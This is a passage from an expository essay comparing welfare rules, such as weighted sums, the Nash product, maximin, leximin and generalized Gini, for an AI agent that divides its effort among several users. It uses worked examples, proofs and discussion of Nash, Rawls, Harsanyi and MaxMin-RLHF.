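But this reply requires very accurate measurements. Suppose the hour is really worth 3 to Ana and 2.9 to Ben, and the designer underestimates Ana's figure by 5% and overestimates Ben's by 5%. The agent then gives Ben everything. A defender can point out that the mistake lowers the total by only 0.1. Hall and colleagues make a similar point about welfare functions in general: if noise changes which of two options is chosen, a continuous function ensures that the two are almost equally good. But they are almost equally good only by the function's own scoring. Ana has lost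 the whole 3, and the small change in the total is reassuring only to those who already accept the sum as the measure of what matters.

Hall and colleagues accept the sum when a designer knows how the users' gains compare and how the system's decisions affect each user. Their example is a grid operator that must cut back the output of people's solar panels. Minimising the total cut is defensible if all the owners have identical rooftop systems and pay the same tariff, but not if they differ in ways the operator cannot check.

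Accurate utility estimates would still not settle the case of the video stream. The user with poor reception may enjoy a clear picture as much as anyone, and the server's estimate of her enjoyment may be exact. She gets little or no power because each frame takes more of it to reach her, which may be no fault of hers. A committed defender of the weighted sum will accept this, since the same power produces more enjoyment elsewhere. Anyone who thinks she is owed a share regardless disagrees with the defender about fairness.

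## The case for multiplying utilities

Maximising Nash social welfare would give the viewer with poor reception a guaranteed minimum without anyone having to set it. That minimum depends on the number of users and on how much the agent could do for each of them.

### Weights that change with the outcome

The outcome with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms, and the sum is easier to analyse. The slope of log u is 1/u. If the agent changes the users' utilities by small amounts d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the sum of logarithms therefore changes by about

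d₁/u₁ + d₂/u₂ + … + dₙ/uₙ

For small changes, the Nash rule works like a weighted sum in which user i has weight 1/uᵢ. At (2, 8), Ana's weight is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/8, so a small gain for Ana counts four times as much as the same gain for Ben. Her weight falls as her utility rises, and at (5, 5) the two weights are equal. A designer who uses the Nash rule doesn't have to guess at these weights, unlike the delivery company's engineers. A user's weight grows without limit as her utility approaches zero, so the agent never leaves anyone at zero if it can give every user positive utility.

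Take again the hour that is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If Ana gets a share t, the sum of logarithms is

log 3 + log t + log 2 + log(1 − t)

The rates 3 and 2 appear only in terms that don't depend on t, so they don't affect the best division. The slope is 1/t − 1/(1 − t), which is zero at t = 1/2, so each user gets half an hour and the utility vector is (1.5, 1). The division would be the same if the hour were worth 300 to Ana. It would also be the same with the diminishing gains 3√t and 2√(1 − t), because the square roots only halve log t and log(1 − t).

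When one user has a stronger claim than another, a designer can use entitlement weights as exponents and maximise u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂. The best division satisfies w₁/t = w₂/(1 − t), which gives Ana the share w₁/(w₁ + w₂). With any number of users, each one's share of the hour is their weight divided by the sum of the weights. Weights of 2 and 1 give Ana 40 minutes and Ben 20. If both weights start at 1, raising Ben's to 1.1 gives him about a minute and a half more, whereas under the weighted sum a slight change around the critical value of 1.5 moved the whole hour.

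Dividing the hour equally lowers total utility from 3 to 2.5. If the hour were worth 300 to Ana, the total would fall from 300 to 151, and a utilitarian would consider that very wasteful. That objection holds only if Ana's 300 and Ben's 2 are in the same units, which is disputed.

### Proportional fairness and the guaranteed share

The next two results require the feasible set to be **convex**, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. This holds when the agent can choose by lottery and evaluates outcomes by expected utility. It also holds for the divided hour, provided the agent may leave some of the time unused.

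Let u* be the feasible utility vector with the largest product, and suppose that everyone's utility in it is above zero. Then every other feasible vector v satisfies the **proportional-fairness condition**:

(v₁ − u₁*)/u₁* + (v₂ − u₂*)/u₂* + … + (vₙ − uₙ*)/uₙ* ≤ 0

Each term is one user's proportional change from u* to v, so the percentage gains never add up to more than the percentage losses. If the agent gives Ana 36 minutes instead of 30, she gains 20% and Ben loses 20%. With diminishing gains, giving Ana 45 minutes would raise her utility by about 22% and lower Ben's by about 29%.

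The proof takes three steps.

1. Move a small fraction ε of the way from u* towards v. Convexity ensures that the agent can do this.
2. User i's utility changes by ε(vᵢ − uᵢ*), and each unit of change counts 1/uᵢ*. The sum of logarithms therefore changes by about ε times the sum of the proportional changes.
3. If that sum were positive, a small enough step would increase the sum of logarithms. But u* already has the largest one, so the sum can't be positive.

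The converse is true even without convexity. If u* passes the test, the ratios vᵢ/uᵢ* average at most 1. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1, and v can't have a larger product than u*.

The guaranteed share follows in two lines. Adding n to both sides of the condition turns it into

v₁/u₁* + v₂/u₂* + … + vₙ/uₙ* ≤ n

Let Mᵢ be the most the agent could do for user i if it ignored everybody else, and let v be an outcome that gives her Mᵢ. The other users' terms are zero or more, because utilities are non-negative, so Mᵢ/uᵢ* alone is at most n. Hence

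uᵢ* ≥ Mᵢ/n

Each of the n users gets at least 1/n of the best the agent could do for them. In the divided hour, Ana gets exactly half of her possible 3 and Ben exactly half of his possible 2. Users whose interests overlap do better. If the agent could also work on a joint task worth 2 to Ana and 1.5 to Ben for the full hour, it would spend the whole hour on that task, and each would get more than half of their best. With entitlement weights, the guaranteed fraction is the user's share of the total weight instead of 1/n.

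With a thousand users, however, guaranteeing each user a thousandth of their best possible utility gives little protection. The guarantee is also small for anyone the agent can barely help. Because the condition adds up percentage gains and losses, small gains for many users can outweigh a heavy loss for one, which defenders of maximin object to.

Without convexity, both results can fail. In the original dessert example, replacing the ice cream with the lemon tart changes Ana's utility by +150% and Ben's by −100%, so the ice cream fails the test although it has the largest product. It also gives Ana only 4, when half of her best is 5. No other dessert in that shop would have given both of them 5. But the Nash rule can miss the guarantee even when some option meets it. Suppose a shop sells the following:

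- lemon tart, worth (10, 0)
- chocolate cake, worth (0, 10)
- fruit salad, worth (5, 5)
- almond slice, worth (4, 8)

The fruit salad gives each person half the utility of their favorite option, but the almond slice has the larger product of utilities, 32 against 25. If the assistant may choose by lottery, it maximizes the product of expected utilities with a 5/6 chance of the almond slice and a 1/6 chance of the tart. That lottery gives expected utilities of about (5, 6.67), so Ana again gets half the utility of her favorite option, but only on average.

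### Nash's bargaining argument

The product first appeared as the answer to a question about bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked what each should expect to gain. He measured their preferences with utilities from expected utility theory and set both utilities to zero for the case in which they don't cooperate. Lotteries between possible agreements make the feasible set convex. The solution has to satisfy four conditions:

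- **Pareto optimality.** No other feasible agreement is better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two people leaves the feasible set unchanged, they get equal utilities. Nash described this as equal bargaining skill.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some agreements become unavailable but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the agreement. Nash didn't list this as an assumption, but he left the units free, and textbooks such as TU Berlin's *Proportional Fairness* count it as a fourth axiom.

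Only the agreement with the largest product of utilities satisfies all four of Nash's axioms: Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. To prove this, Nash rescaled the utilities so that this agreement became (1, 1). No feasible point then has u₁ + u₂ above 2, which is the proportional-fairness condition for two people. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every point in the square were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) remains the solution when only the points in the feasible set are available. By scale invariance, undoing the rescaling turns this solution back into the agreement with the largest product.

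Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The trade includes the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the total would be higher but the product would fall to 56. Giving Jack the ball reduces Bill's gain by 14% and raises Jack's by 25%.

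Scale invariance rules out maximin and the equal-weight sum. Both can satisfy the theorem's other three conditions, given a suitable way of breaking ties, but their results depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. Pareto optimality matters least, because the theorem would still hold if that condition were replaced by a requirement that the solution give both people more than zero.

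Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more controversial. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have had. In the shop with the almond slice, it chooses a lottery worth about (5.7, 5.7), whereas the Nash rule chooses (5, 6.67). Neither lottery includes the chocolate cake. But if the shop runs out of cake, the most Ben could have had falls from 10 to 8, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (6.25, 5), while the Nash solution stays the same.

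It isn't obvious which response is better. Nash defends independence by arguing that two people who agree on a fair bargain should be willing to rule out other bargains without reopening the discussion. Someone who prefers the other solution can reply that the cake was relevant, since it showed how much Ben was giving up.

An agent that serves Ana and Ben is also not bargaining with them. The theorem applies to it only if Ana and Ben should get what equally skilled bargainers would expect. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, accept this condition for public services because people have to agree on how to run them. They suggest that New York's 73-year dispute over charging drivers to enter Manhattan might have ended sooner if planners had aimed for the highest Nash welfare. That is speculation,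 but it shows why the bargaining argument appeals to people who need users to accept a system.

### Ranking outcomes without comparing units

A second argument drops the bargainers and asks how a society should rank outcomes. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assumed that one alternative, which they called the origin, is among the worst for everybody. They measured each person's utility from there. Their ranking of lotteries has to satisfy the following conditions:

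- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option, so does society.
- **Independence and neutrality.** The ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences among those options and the origin. Other alternatives and the names of the options make no difference.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping people's names makes no difference either.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in utilities don't make the ranking jump.

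Only Nash social welfare, with the origin as the zero point, meets all the conditions. Preferences among lotteries don't provide a common unit for different people's utilities, so even with the origin fixed at zero, each person's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number, and the ranking must stay the same.

For example, suppose society ranked (4, 4) above (2, 8). Doubling Ana's utilities and halving Ben's turns these vectors into (8, 2) and (4, 4), so society would also have to rank (8, 2) above (4, 4). By anonymity, (8, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 8), so (4, 4) would be both better and worse than (2, 8). The opposite ranking leads to the same contradiction, so the two vectors, which both have a product of 16, must tie. The same argument shows that any two vectors with equal products tie, and the Pareto condition then implies that vectors with larger products rank higher.

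Without anonymity, users may have different exponents. Elokda and colleagues base their case for Nash welfare on this version of the result. They object to the usual description of the rule as a compromise between fairness and efficiency, because weighing one user's loss against another's gain requires a common unit. On their account, the rule compares each user's improvement only with that user's own benchmark.

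Harsanyi also started from preferences among lotteries, but he derived a sum of utilities using his independence axiom, which differs from independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Nash rule violates that axiom when it multiplies expected utilities, while the sum needs a common unit of utility or weights that stand in for one. Anyone choosing between the two theorems has to decide which of these drawbacks is more acceptable.

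Ignoring units also has a practical benefit. Elokda and colleagues consider a highway on which a controller decides who may use the fast lanes. If priority went to drivers with the highest stated urgency, everyone would state a higher number. Under the Nash rule, a user gains nothing by multiplying all her ratings by 100, but she can still gain by misstating some of them. In the shop that offered (1, 12), (3, 6) and (4, 4), the Nash rule selects (3, 6). If Ana falsely rates that dessert at 1, its product drops from 18 to 6, and the rule selects (4, 4), which she prefers.

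### Networks that settle at proportional fairness

The term "proportional fairness" comes from research on communication networks in the late 1990s. A computer that sends data over the internet has no information about how much capacity other people need. Under the internet's transmission protocol, TCP, it raises its sending rate until the network loses some of the data, then cuts the rate and starts again. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) analysed general versions of such schemes and proved that the rates settle at a proportionally fair optimum.

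Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, describes a simple version. Sender r transmits at rate xᵣ and has a fixed weight wᵣ. Each link returns congestion signals, and a heavier load produces more signals per unit of traffic. If pᵣ is the number of signals per unit along the sender's route, the rate changes at a speed proportional to

wᵣ − xᵣpᵣ

The first term raises the rate steadily, and the second cuts it in proportion to the signals received. The rate stops changing when xᵣ = wᵣ/pᵣ. Kelly proves that the weighted sum of the logarithms of the rates, minus a penalty for congestion in the network, keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. No computer in the network calculates that quantity or has access to any other user's rate.

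In a simple example, two links in a row can each carry 1 unit of traffic. One sender uses both links, and two others each use a different one. If the first sender sends x, each of the others can send 1 − x.

| Rule | Long route | Each short route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Maximizing the sum gives the long route nothing, because it uses capacity on two links. Proportional fairness gives it exactly the guaranteed third of its best rate. Maximin gives every route the same rate, regardless of the extra capacity the long route uses. Kelly writes that proportional fairness favours smaller flows "less emphatically" than maximin does.

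Mobile phone networks use the changing weights more directly. According to TU Berlin, every modern cellular system since 4G uses a proportional-fair scheduler. In each time slot, which can be as short as half a millisecond, the scheduler divides the rate each phone could receive now by that phone's recent average. It then serves the phone with the highest ratio, so each phone tends to get its turn when its reception is better than usual. If Ana's phone has averaged 10 and could now get 12, while Ben's has averaged 2 and could get 3, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.5, and Ben's phone goes first. Dividing by the average applies the weight 1/uᵢ.

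These networks show that the objective is workable on a huge scale, but they are weaker evidence that an agent should multiply utilities, because their engineers multiply data rates. If doubling a slow connection helps a person as much as doubling a fast one, then utility is the logarithm of the rate, and a utilitarian would choose the same allocation. Kelly also shows that if users choose their own weights and pay for them, the network maximises total utility minus costs. Not every version of TCP aims at proportional fairness, either. Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control* associates TCP Vegas with a logarithmic function and TCP Tahoe with a different one.

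In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) apply the objective to learning agents that have their own interests and are tempted to exploit one another. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected long-run reward plus α times the logarithms of the others' rewards. Suppose two agents get 4 each if they cooperate, while one that exploits a cooperator gets 5 and leaves it with 1. According to the formula Xu and colleagues derive, cooperation is stable once α reaches about 0.16. If the agents added plain rewards instead, α would have to be at least 0.33. The threshold is lower with logarithms because they reflect proportional changes, and the victim loses three quarters of its reward while the exploiter gains only a quarter.

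### Goods that nobody can split

For goods that can be divided, such as time, the Nash rule has another attractive property, which Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, trace to earlier economists. Suppose each person's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. Give everyone the same amount of play money, and set prices so that everything sells when each person buys their favourite affordable bundle. The resulting allocations are exactly those with the largest product of utilities. They are also **envy-free**, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, because everyone had the same budget and could have bought it.

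With one piano and two people who want it, envy is unavoidable. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, **envy-freeness up to one good**. Ana may envy Ben only if removing some single good from his bundle would end her envy. They prove that every allocation with the largest product of utilities meets this standard and is Pareto optimal, provided some allocation gives everyone positive utility. Taking turns picking also limits envy to one good, but it doesn't ensure Pareto optimality.

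The problem arose on Spliddit, a website that divides goods among people who each distribute 1,000 points over them. In January 2016, one of four brothers dividing an inheritance of furniture tried the site's demonstration with three people and five goods, all worth 200 points to everyone. The site's method at the time gave one person three goods and the others one each, and he asked why. Removing one good from the largest bundle would still leave two, so the other people would still envy its owner. If the goods are instead divided two, two and one, the product of the three people's points is 4/3 as large, and removing one good from either larger bundle ends the envy. Maximizing the sum of points wouldn't favor either division, because every division totals 1,000 points.

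The proof that the product limits envy in this way uses a single transfer. Suppose Ana envies Ben. Among the goods in his bundle that she values, let g be the one with the lowest ratio of his value to hers. Let a be the value of g to Ana and b its value to Ben.

1. Moving g to Ana can't increase the product, so (u_Ana + a)(u_Ben − b) ≤ u_Ana × u_Ben. Rearranging gives u_Ben ≤ (b/a)(u_Ana + a).
2. Let V be the value of Ben's whole bundle to Ana. Because g has the lowest ratio of b to a, that ratio is at most u_Ben/V.
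3. Together these give V ≤ u_Ana + a, or V − a ≤ u_Ana. Without g, Ben's bundle is worth no more to Ana than her own.

Caragiannis and colleagues also tested the Nash rule against a stricter standard, the maximin share, which is the value a person could secure by dividing all the goods into one bundle per person and choosing last. The rule guarantees only about 62% of this share for two people and 50% for three. But on 1,281 real divisions from Spliddit, it gave everyone their full share in more than 95% of cases and never gave anyone less than three quarters of it. Spliddit adopted the rule in May 2016. Finding the best allocation is computationally hard in general, although their program handled 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds.

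The household's choice between adding and multiplying didn't explain why anyone should set the power mean's parameter at exactly p = 0. One argument comes from the division of indivisible goods. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that among rules that maximise a function of people's utilities, only the Nash rule guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, showed that among such rules that are continuous and always count a gain for one person as an improvement, only the Nash rule guarantees even the weaker standard of envy-freeness up to k goods, for any fixed number k.

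An example with identical goods shows why. Suppose the agent has 100 of them, each worth 1 to Ana and 4 to Ben. The Nash rule gives 50 to each. At p = 0.5, Ben gets 80 and Ana gets 20, so she would have to disregard 60 of his goods before she stopped envying him. Maximin gives 80 to Ana and 20 to Ben, so he would have to disregard 60 of hers. With 1,000 goods, the gap grows to 600 under both rules, so no fixed k is large enough.

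Celine and colleagues turn this into a proof by letting the number of goods grow. If a rule limits envy to k goods, it must divide identical goods almost equally, because k becomes negligible. Let x be the utility vector of the equal division. Any other division has a vector y for which the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ add up to n, so the rule must score x at least as high as y. This is the proportional-fairness condition again. They apply it to many tiny steps to show that the score must stay the same when one person's utility is multiplied by any number and another's is divided by the same number, which is true only of functions of the product.

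A utilitarian will object to the equal division, because each good benefits Ben four times as much as Ana. Envy-freeness doesn't involve that comparison, since Ana judges both bundles by her own values. The theorem therefore supports the Nash rule only for people who already think the comparison is illegitimate or irrelevant. Many of an agent's decisions also don't produce separate bundles. When the household eats one dessert or a team meets at one time, Ben has nothing separate for Ana to envy. Caragiannis and colleagues note that the known guarantees for such public decisions are weaker.

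### What a choice of weights can do

The Nash rule with equal exponents gives one compromise, and changing the exponents can give others. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, every Pareto optimal point where all utilities are above zero maximizes the weighted product for some choice of exponents. Kelly observes the same about networks, where suitable weights can produce any allocation of rates.

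Finding the exponents is simple. Let p be the desired point. Because the set is convex, some ordinary weights c₁, …, cₙ make p the best point under a weighted sum. Use the exponents

wᵢ = cᵢpᵢ / (c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ)

For any other feasible point v, the weighted average of the ratios vᵢ/pᵢ is then at most 1. The weighted geometric mean of these ratios never exceeds their weighted average, so v can't have a larger weighted product than p. In the divided hour, the ordinary weights are 1 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben. If the designer wants Ana to have 50 minutes, the desired point is (2.5, 1/3), and the exponents are 5/6 and 1/6.

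The weighted sum could only make that division tie with all the others, while the weighted product makes it the unique best. But the formula also gives exponents for lopsided divisions. A designer who multiplies utilities with an exponent of 0.999 for Ana and 0.001 for Ben leaves Ben less than four seconds. The argument for equal shares rests on symmetry or anonymity and applies only if the users have equal claims. Elokda and colleagues, for instance, would allow emergency carers a larger weight than other road users.

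When the set of achievable utilities isn't convex, maximizing a weighted product can still miss some compromises, whatever the weights. If the only options for two users are (10, 1), (1, 10) and (3, 3), then for any exponents that add up to 1, at least one of the first two options scores √10 (about 3.16) or more, while the third scores 3. If the compromise were worth 3.5 to each user, a product with equal exponents would select it, but no weighted sum would.

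## The case for putting the worst-off user first

An agent that multiplies utilities protects its users from zero, but not from a heavy loss that brings small gains to many others. Suppose it serves 101 users and considers a change that would halve one user's utility and raise everyone else's by a fraction g. The product goes up if

½ × (1 + g)¹⁰⁰ > 1

An agent that maximizes Nash social welfare, the product of its users' utilities, would make a change that halves one user's utility if each of a hundred others gained more than about 0.7%. If the hundred gained 5% each, the agent would make the change even if the remaining user lost 99% of her utility.

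The plain sum protects a user from such a loss only slightly less than the product does. If all 101 users start with the same utility, halving one user's utility raises the sum once the others gain more than 0.5% each, while the product requires gains of about 0.7%. The product protects the loser noticeably better only if she was already badly off. If she starts at 1 and the others at 10, gains of just over 0.05% each are enough to raise the sum, while the product still requires about 0.7%.

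An egalitarian will object that hardly any of the hundred would notice a gain of 0.7%, while the other user loses half of what the agent does for her. The hundred small gains add up to a large total that no single person enjoys. If everyone starts equally well off, maximin rules out the change however many people gain and however much, because her loss lowers the minimum.

Maximin protects the lowest utility level but doesn't protect each person's current level. If the loser had started at 10 and the others at 1, halving her utility to raise each of theirs by 0.7% would count as an improvement under maximin.

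### Maximin and its refinement

Suppose the household assistant has to book one of two holidays, with utilities (9, 3) and (4, 4) for Ana and Ben. The first has the larger sum, 12 against 8, and the larger product, 27 against 16. The second has the larger minimum, 4 against 3, so an assistant using maximin would book it.

A defender of maximin can justify this choice to each of them. Ben could object to the first holiday because it leaves him with 3 when both of them could have had at least 4. Ana could object that the second gives her 5 less than the first, but satisfying her would leave Ben with less than she would get from the second.

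Under maximin, Ana gives up 5 so that Ben can gain 1. Among the power means, only those with p below about −2.07 give the same result. This corresponds to an inequality aversion of more than 3, far above the median in Layard and Oparina's survey.

Maximin ranks (5, 8) and (5, 10) equally, although the second is better for one user and worse for nobody. **Leximin** breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off users, so it selects (5, 10). It gives the second worst-off user the same absolute priority over everyone above them that maximin gives the worst-off. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (2021) discusses a version that ranks (6, 6, 2) above (55, 5, 2), where one person gives up 49 so that another can gain 1.

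### Rawls's argument and how far it reaches

The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their own talents, wealth and convictions from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational for them to choose the option with the best worst case, because their choice is permanent and anybody could live with the worst position under his principles, which might not be true under utilitarianism. One of those principles, the difference principle, allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Harsanyi's imaginary observer, who assumes an equal chance of being anyone, instead prefers the highest average utility. Rawlsians reply that nobody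 should gamble with basic liberties based on an assumed probability.

Little of this applies to a household assistant. Ben can live with a disappointing dessert, and the household chooses again next week. Rawls also measured people's positions by their rights, opportunities and income, not by how satisfied they were. He meant his principle for a society's main institutions, and called maximin "a macro not a micro principle" that does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Gibson argues that a rule for dividing utilities is not Rawlsian, because Rawls wanted institutions that people could justify to one another and did not require every transaction to be just.

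In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. A designer can therefore adopt the standard without relying on the veil of ignorance. The veil-of-ignorance argument comes closest to fitting an agent whose decisions are hard to reverse and concern something people cannot do without, such as housing.

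### The user who is hard to please

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against the difference principle with examples. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. Harsanyi says the principle requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is less fortunate. But this doesn't clearly follow, because if an untreated patient counts as zero, the minimum is zero either way, and leximin then favors treating the otherwise healthy patient, who gains more.

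Harsanyi's other example is more convincing. A society can spend its leftover resources on advanced lessons for a person with an exceptional gift and passion for mathematics, or on training for a person with a severe learning disability, who might learn to tie shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin chooses the training, however small the benefit and however much the lessons would mean to the first person. When Rawls replied that maximin was not meant for small-scale cases, Harsanyi answered that a country could face the same choice between hundreds of thousands of students, and asked how many people had to be involved before the principles of morality were supposed to change.

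The problem for a shared assistant is a user who dislikes nearly everything, like Oscar the Grouch from *Sesame Street*. Suppose the assistant has two options, which give Ana and Oscar utilities of (10, 0.1) and (1, 0.11). Maximin selects the second, so Ana loses nine tenths of her utility and Oscar gains 0.01. Leximin does the same, since Ana's utility counts only when Oscar's is tied. The first option has a much higher sum (10.1 against 1.11) and product (1 against 0.11). Under the Nash rule, Oscar's gain of 10% could justify a loss to Ana of at most about 9%.

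Maximin also gives most of the assistant's time to whoever gains least from it, the reverse of the weighted sum. When an hour of work is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, maximin gives Ana 24 minutes and Ben 36, so that both end up with 1.2. If Ana instead shares the hour with Oscar, to whom it is worth only 0.1, he gets 58 minutes and she gets 2, and both end up with slightly less than 0.1. An even split would have given Ana 1.5 and Oscar 0.05.

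Users who are easy to please could learn to give low ratings like Oscar's. In the choice between holidays, Ana can get the one she prefers by dividing all her ratings by 10. The options become (0.9, 3) and (0.4, 4), and maximin now selects the first. Such rescaling doesn't change which option the Nash rule selects.

A defender of maximin might reply that if the figures are right, Oscar gets almost nothing from the assistant, and that even with a utility of 1, Ana has about nine times as much as he does. This reply works best when the utilities describe people's whole lives. An assistant's utilities usually describe only what the assistant does, so the user with the lowest utility may be content with life but picky about desserts.

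### Training a language model for its worst-served group

The best-known application of maximin to language models dates from 2024. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began with an argument against training on a single reward model. Such a model fits an average of the groups' preferences in which each group counts in proportion to its size. The researchers measured how much a group loses, by its own standards, when it gets this shared language model instead of one trained for it alone. They proved that the loss is at least a positive constant times

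ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the people who gave feedback, and ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups. The minimum loss therefore grows as a group becomes smaller or its preferences become more unusual.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. But when two groups want different things, any one language model will fall short of what a separate model could do for at least one of them, whichever welfare function it maximises. The result is a good reason to learn each group's rewards separately. It doesn't favour maximin over the product, and Chakraborty and colleagues take maximin from the theory of social choice as a further step. Their objective is to maximise

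(the lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

The second term keeps training from changing the language model too much, and β sets how strongly. The method has three steps.

1. Assign each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
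3. At every step of training the language model, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the language model to raise it.

In a first experiment, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% of people preferred positive reviews and the other 20% preferred short ones. It wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with the new method. A review can easily satisfy both groups, so the experiment required little trade-off.

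A second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a small model for its time, and GPT-4 simulated the people giving feedback. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group but fell to 42.0% for the second, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often the trained model won according to each group's preferences, for three pairs of groups.

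| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with the bottom row, MaxMin-RLHF improved the second group's results by 10 to 15 points without lowering the first group's. But its reward models learned from equally large groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF improved on that row by only 2 to 8 points for the second group. Chakraborty and colleagues also didn't test a method that learned separate rewards and then added or multiplied them, so the improvement may come mostly from the separate reward models rather than from maximin.

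MaxMin-RLHF became the standard method for treating groups fairly in this kind of training. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) then found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that it works poorly when the worst-off group is a small minority. In their version of the film-review task, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. This happens because a small group supplies too few comparisons to train a reliable reward model. Maximin makes the problem worse because it steers all of training by the rewards of the worst-off group, which may be the group the designer knows least about.

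Their remedy keeps the maximin objective but gives the reward models a shared layer, which learns from all the groups what they have in common. With a minority of 1%, this raised the minority's average score on film reviews from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 when training used the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, where the groups wanted either brief or detailed explanations, the shared layer helped minorities of up to 10%, but the original method did better at 15% and 20%.

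Even with good data, the designer has to work out which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the number of comparisons sufficient for this can grow with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others. Halving Δ can multiply that number by 16. *APPA* (2026) objects that training only on the worst-off group discards the other groups' rewards and can stall once that group improves.

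### Weights that depend on rank

A middle course between the sum and maximin is to give the worst-off user the most weight without ignoring everyone else. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the **generalized Gini welfare function**, which John Weymark had introduced in 1981 in work on income inequality. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and computes

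G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

The weights add up to 1 and belong to positions in the ranking rather than to particular people, so swapping Ana's and Ben's utilities doesn't change the score. A transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises the score, provided it is smaller than the gap between them. The function approaches the average as the weights become equal, maximin as all the weight moves to the lowest position, and leximin as each weight becomes vastly larger than the next.

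With a weight of 0.9 on the worse-off user and 0.1 on the other, the assistant books the holiday worth (4, 4), which scores 4, over the one worth (9, 3), which scores 3.6. But it won't cut Ana's utility from 10 to 1 to raise Oscar's from 0.1 to 0.11, because (10, 0.1) scores 1.09 and (1, 0.11) scores about 0.2. A unit of utility for the worse-off user counts as much as nine for the other, so the priority is strong but not absolute. In the 101-user case, if all start with equal utility and the lowest position has a weight of ½, halving one user's utility is justified only if the other hundred each gain more than 50%.

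Researchers still use the function as a fairness objective for learning agents, for example in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Unlike the product, it can favor an outcome that gives one user zero. With weights of 0.9 on the lower score and 0.1 on the higher, (50, 0) scores 5 and beats (4, 4), which scores 4. It can also give one user all of a resource that could be shared. When the assistant divides an hour worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, any weight on the lower score between 0.5 and 0.6 gives Ana the whole hour. Above 0.6, the division jumps to 24 minutes for Ana and 36 for Ben, the same as under maximin.

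## Whether users' utilities can be compared

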